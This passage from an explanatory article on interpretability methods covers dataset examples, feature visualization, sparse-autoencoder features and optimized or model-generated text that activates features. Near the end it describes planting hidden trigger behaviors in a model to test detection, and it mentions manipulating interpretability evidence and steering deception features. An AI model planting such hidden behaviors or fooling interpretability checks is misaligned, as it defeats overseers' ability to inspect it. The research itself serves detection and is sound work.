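Someone who sees only the extremes has to predict the same activation for both units at x = 0.5, and will be wrong by about half the activation range or more for at least one of them. A longer list of top examples wouldn't help, because both functions rise all the way from 0 to 1 and so rank the inputs in the same order, which makes the lists identical at any length. But the inputs that produce an activation of about 0.5 are at opposite ends of the input range for the two units, so one such example from each is enough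 to tell them apart.

In this case, the researcher could also tell the units apart by recording the activation of each top example. At x = 0.95, the first unit's activation has fallen to 0.36, while the second's is still almost exactly 1. This won't always work, because two simple functions can have the same five or ten highest points and still behave very differently near them, as Geirhos and colleagues point out. Sampling the middle of the range rules out descriptions that fit only the extremes, but it can't guarantee a correct description, because images can vary in so many ways that any sample may miss something.

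The theorem is about the worst case, and Geirhos and colleagues do not establish how often trained networks contain units that are this misleading. The participants in the first experiment did much better than chance. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because their test photographs came from the extremes and a person's guesses can happen to be right for a particular unit. But there is no known way to tell in advance which units those are.

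Some evidence suggests that the problem occurs in practice. In part of a 2023 study, Zimmermann and colleagues kept the references for two versions of ResNet-50 the same but used slightly less extreme test photographs, from the 99th percentile of activations. Accuracy fell almost to chance with optimized references. It also dropped sharply with photographs as references, and fell further when the test photographs came from the 95th and 85th percentiles.

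These photographs probably didn't reflect a separate kind of behavior, since the units' activations had a single peak and tapered off smoothly. So top photographs, like optimized examples, give people little idea of what a unit does below its maximum. This is a good reason to look at examples from the rest of the range, but the experiment doesn't show how much they would help, because no participants saw them as references.

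The theorem also suggests that simpler units should be easier to understand. Geirhos and colleagues tested this on 84 units of InceptionV1 by comparing measures of simplicity with people's accuracy when they had optimized images as references. They started the optimization from top photographs and measured how sharply it changed direction in its first few steps. Units with smaller changes tended to be easier to interpret (the correlation between the angle of the change and accuracy was −0.36). But another measure of simplicity, how far the whole optimization strayed from a straight line, had almost no relationship with accuracy. Geirhos and colleagues call the evidence preliminary.

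Geirhos and colleagues recommend always adding dataset examples to feature visualizations, and using the visualizations to explore what a unit might do but not to confirm it. They also warn that using both kinds of example can still fail, because someone who controls the model can manipulate both. Even without manipulation, the photographs that activate a unit most are a weak check on an optimized image, because they too come from the extreme end of the unit's activation range.

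## Applying the practice to language models

Researchers who study language models have relied mostly on dataset examples, because optimized text is much harder to make than optimized images. A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Unlike a pixel, a token can't be changed by a tiny amount, only swapped for another token. Gradient ascent can adjust the vector that represents a token inside the model, but the result usually matches no real token. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent Dreaming for Language Models*, explain that replacing the adjusted vector with the nearest real token can leave the activation low, as a 2018 attempt with the language model BERT showed.

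Search also takes less computation than optimization. One pass through a large collection of text can find the top passages for thousands of units, while optimization has to start again for each unit. A single run of Thompson and colleagues' method took about 200 seconds on one graphics processor.

### SAE features and tests of what they do

Search became even more attractive when researchers turned to SAE features, because one sparse autoencoder can produce millions of them. The autoencoder takes a model's activations x at one point and gives each feature i its own activation:

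fᵢ(x) = max(0, wᵢ · x + bᵢ)

It then rebuilds x as a constant plus the sum of fᵢ(x) dᵢ, where dᵢ is the feature's direction. If x̂ is the rebuilt version, training reduces

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ(x) ‖dᵢ‖

The first term penalizes poor reconstruction, and the second penalizes feature activity, so only a few features respond to each token. Researchers hope that each feature then responds to one thing, which would largely solve the 2017 article's problem of choosing good directions.

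Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) applied this method to a small one-layer model in *Towards Monosemanticity*. They showed each feature's top examples along with passages from the rest of its activation range. For features that matched an easily recognized kind of token, such as Arabic script, they also calculated how much more likely those tokens were when the feature was active. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained autoencoders with up to 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. Many of those features were too abstract to check by counting tokens, so the researchers had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate how well a feature's description fit the text that activated it, from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clean match).

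*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) summarizes earlier findings that top examples lead to descriptions that are concise and specific but miss much of what a feature responds to. Random samples cover more contexts, but samples taken across set activation levels can lead to descriptions that are too broad.

Both Anthropic studies also tested how features affect the output. In the small model, artificially activating the Arabic feature produced Arabic text. Templeton and colleagues changed the activations of features in Claude 3 Sonnet, including ones for deception and sycophancy, and the output changed in ways that fit the features' descriptions.

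These tests only partly replace optimized images. If a feature responds to passages about a bridge and also makes the model write about that bridge, a coincidence in the corpus is an unlikely explanation for both. But the tests measure only the effects of activating the feature. They can't show what activates it, which optimized images were meant to do, so the feature may be responding to the bridge's name or to some other part of those passages.

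A description can accurately capture the inputs that activate a feature and still miss some of the feature's effects on the output. *SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) scored descriptions of features in Gemma-2-9B separately on how well they captured each. Between 70 and 90 percent of the way through the model, the input score stayed above 80 percent while the output score fell to its lowest level.

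### How a corpus can create a false pattern

The main warning about using dataset examples alone comes from *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, by Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021). They took individual neurons and other directions in BERT and collected the sentences that most strongly activated each one in four datasets, including Wikipedia and a collection of books. People then looked for a pattern in each set of sentences.

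For a given direction, the sentences from one dataset often had an obvious theme, while those from another dataset could have a different but equally obvious one. A researcher with only one of the datasets would have had a convincing explanation and no sign that anything was wrong.

Bolukbasi and colleagues found that the top examples for a direction in BERT can suggest different themes in different datasets. They traced this partly to the datasets, each of which contains only a narrow slice of possible English, and partly to the way BERT represents sentences. Similar sentences have similar activations, so the sentences furthest along almost any direction are likely to resemble each other. A coherent set of top examples is therefore weak evidence that the direction represents their common theme, and more examples from the same dataset don't strengthen it. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommended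 testing each explanation on several datasets.

### Optimizing text directly

Optimized text can go beyond any dataset, but without constraints it is gibberish. Thompson and colleagues balance a prompt's activation against its fluency, which plays the part that regularization plays for images. For a prompt t of n tokens, they maximize

L(t) = f(t) − (λ/n) Σᵢ H(m(t≤ᵢ), tᵢ₊₁)

where f(t) is the activation and H measures how improbable each token is, according to a language model m, given the tokens before it. A larger λ favors more ordinary text.

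Because tokens are discrete, the method uses the gradient only to suggest replacements. It picks 512 promising tokens for each position, makes 32 variants of each prompt by replacing one token, and runs the variants through the model to measure their actual activations. It keeps the best prompt for each of eight values of λ, then repeats the process 300 times. The researcher gets a series of prompts, from fluent ones with moderate activations to strange ones with high activations.

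Thompson and colleagues ran this 60 times on neuron 5 in layer 10 of Pythia-12B. Nearly all the prompts with an activation above 5 contained a phrase used to introduce an example. These are some of them, with lower cross-entropy meaning more fluent text:

| Prompt | Activation | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Use this to program to a specific frequency, so for example | 7.34 | 3.48 |
| priced in relation to the previous price (ie example, if | 6.71 | 3.81 |
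| Select Correspond with Source (For exampl, | 8.06 | 6.85 |
| Longlowball in percent apart used number (so for example | 10.13 | 7.68 |

The neuron also responded to the Spanish "ejemplo" and strongly to "exmaple", a misspelling that a researcher would need a large corpus to find. Some prompts combined phrases, such as "ie for example". Thompson and colleagues took this as a sign that the neuron detects several phrases and responds more when more than one is present. People rarely write such combinations, but they are a useful clue about how the neuron works.

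Many unrelated prompts activated the neuron at levels below 5, so "example neuron" describes only the top of its activation range well. The highest activation in each run ranged from 2.4 to 10.2, so a single run could have missed the pattern.

At a cross-entropy of 4, typical of ordinary text, the optimized prompts produced activations 1 to 1.5 higher than those of the top examples from 500 million tokens. For random directions, however, a search of 100 million tokens did slightly better than optimization when Thompson and colleagues excluded prompts that were much less fluent than ordinary text.

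Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2025), in *ADAPT*, tried to make optimization more reliable. They found that the gradient predicted only unreliably which replacements would help, and that runs from the same starting prompt could end at very different activations. Their method first builds promising prompts token by token. It then alternates gradient-guided replacements with replacements that the language model considers likely, and it keeps three groups of prompts separate so that one early success can't displace the rest. On 486 SAE features of Gemma 2 2B, it reached a higher activation than Thompson and colleagues' method 79 percent of the time.

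Three raters, one of them an author, judged prompts for 60 features on a five-point scale. ADAPT's prompts scored higher than those from a simpler gradient method. Adding a fluency penalty to the simpler method did not noticeably change its ratings, so readable text may matter less than finding the right pattern.

The raters saw each prompt beside a description of the feature and its top dataset examples, and the highest rating required a close match with those examples. A prompt that showed the same pattern in another language could get only a 4. The ratings therefore show that optimization often finds the same patterns as a search of the dataset, but they can't show whether it finds anything more.

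### Training a model to write activating text

De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Interpreting Any Residual Stream Direction by Scaling Activation Inversion*, trained a model to write activating text so that they wouldn't have to optimize a new prompt for every direction. They started with a copy of Qwen3.6-27B. The copy receives a direction v and writes a short text x, which gets the score

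s(v, x) = maxₜ cos(v, hₜ(x))

Here hₜ(x) is the original model's activation vector at token t. The cosine is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. The copy was trained first on real passages paired with directions, then with reinforcement learning that rewarded higher scores.

The researchers compared its texts with the best passages from a corpus of 10 million tokens. On one task, the generated texts were much better, and on another they were much worse:

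| Measure | Generated texts | Corpus passages |
|---|---|---|
| Steering vectors identified from eight texts | 95.8% | 61.4% |
| Steering vectors identified from one text | 93.7% | 42.8% |
| Activating passages that SAE feature descriptions accepted | 38% | 71% |
| Non-activating passages that the descriptions rejected | 99% | 91% |
| Effective number of different texts among eight | 2.2 | 2.9 |

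A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a model's activations to push its output towards a concept. De Schamphelaere and colleagues made one for each of 334 concepts by taking the average activations for texts with the concept and subtracting the average for texts without it. They gave a judge model, GPT-5.6 Sol, texts for a vector and had it choose the vector's concept from ten options.

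The corpus passages were sometimes only loosely related to the vector. For a vector representing a wish to remove safety precautions, the search returned a religious passage about good deeds, while a generated text complained that restrictions limit "the good that could be done". The corpus was limited to 10 million tokens, and a larger one would probably have contained better matches.

The other task used 512 SAE features. Claude Sonnet 5 read 16 examples of each feature and wrote a description. It then used the description to predict which of 40 new corpus passages would activate the feature. When the description was based on generated texts, the model rarely picked a passage that didn't activate the feature, but it missed most of the passages that did.

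For example, nearly all the texts generated for one feature reported that an analysis had identified "numerous" or "dozens" of known compounds, so the resulting description was about that stock phrasing. The corpus passages included genetics and drug research, which led to a broader description about reporting scientific discoveries. The broader description was right 88 percent of the time, compared with 62 percent for the one based on generated texts.

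A single clear example is often enough to choose one concept from ten, but a good description has to cover the different contexts in which a feature responds. De Schamphelaere and colleagues attribute the narrow descriptions to their training objective, which rewards the best match and has no diversity term, unlike the 2017 method for varied images. They also measured how closely eight texts resembled the feature's other activating passages, and the corpus passages covered those passages better.

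Choosing the 16 most varied of 64 generated texts raised the acceptance rate for activating passages only slightly, from 38 to 40 percent. All 64 texts may show just one facet of the feature. The descriptions missed more passages at every level of activation, so the problem isn't limited to weak responses.

The comparison somewhat favors the corpus examples, because the test passages were also corpus text and the corpus examples gave the describing model almost twice as much text. De Schamphelaere and colleagues did not run the reverse test of classifying generated texts.

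None of their tests of descriptions gave the describing model both corpus passages and generated texts. In the closest experiment, a language model read 16 corpus passages for a feature and wrote new texts. At least one of eight new texts activated the feature 95 percent of the time, compared with 89 percent for texts written from the direction alone. For the rarest quarter of features, the figures were about 85 and 62 percent. Corpus passages can therefore help a model write text that activates a feature, but the experiment didn't test whether the new texts improve a description. A direct test would compare descriptions based on 16 corpus passages with descriptions based on eight corpus passages and eight generated texts, and check them on new text from both sources.

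The trained writer also has biases, much as a learned image prior does. For a vector representing structured lists, all 64 of the writer's texts were lists, but the items were political, and the judge chose a concept based on the politics. Because the score uses only the best-matching token, much of a text may contribute little to its score.

A high score can therefore leave the explanation uncertain, and a text with a low score can still be informative. De Schamphelaere and colleagues also made 32 changes to the model that each planted a hidden behavior, such as producing words about rage after the word "Norway". When they gave the writer the direction that each change added to the activations, its texts named the hidden output 85 percent of the time. Corpus passages did so 2 percent of the time for the 16 changes included in the full search. Yet the generated texts matched those directions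 about as weakly as the best corpus passages matched random directions. The researchers could recognize the right answers because they had planted the behaviors, but the activations alone wouldn't have confirmed those answers.

### Writing new text to test a description

New text can also test an existing description of a feature. He et al. have a language model write texts that fit the description, then run them through the model under study. If none of the texts activates the feature, the description is probably wrong or too vague. They also use the highest activation as a reward to train a model that writes descriptions.

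The public database Neuronpedia described one feature of Gemma-2-9B as relating to web development and programming instructions, but a text based on that description did not activate the feature. A model trained by He and colleagues instead described the feature as responding to the programming language Dart and its core library. A text based on this second description produced an activation of 135.5, compared with the highest value Neuronpedia had recorded, 80.6.

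The text repeated several code terms from the description, so the result doesn't show which of them mattered. This check also tends to miss descriptions that are too narrow. If a feature responds to many kinds of scientific discovery, a description that mentions only chemical compounds could still pass. Testing the description on varied corpus passages would show what it leaves out.

But the choice of corpus passages can change the result. Van der Ben and colleagues tested this with SAE features from Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B by varying the corpus, the random draw of activating examples, the model that wrote the descriptions and the wording of the descriptions. They measured reliability on a scale where 1 means differences in score come entirely from the features, and values near 0 mean scores are mostly noise.

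When the task was to predict which passages activate a feature, rewording the description gave reliabilities of 0.82 and 0.93 for the two models, while drawing different examples from the same corpus gave only 0.18 and 0.07. The ten highest-scoring features from one draw overlapped with those from another about as much as chance would predict, or less.

Changing the corpus also made scores unreliable. Some of the variation may be real, since a feature can respond to something that appears mainly in computer code. But scores also differed between two collections of general web text, which is harder to explain that way.

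Average scores were much steadier than scores for individual features. The large gap that De Schamphelaere and colleagues found across hundreds of features is therefore more trustworthy than any one feature's score, including the scores in the example about scientific discoveries. Van der Ben and colleagues recommend repeating the evaluation with several random draws and reporting the corpus and how the examples were chosen.
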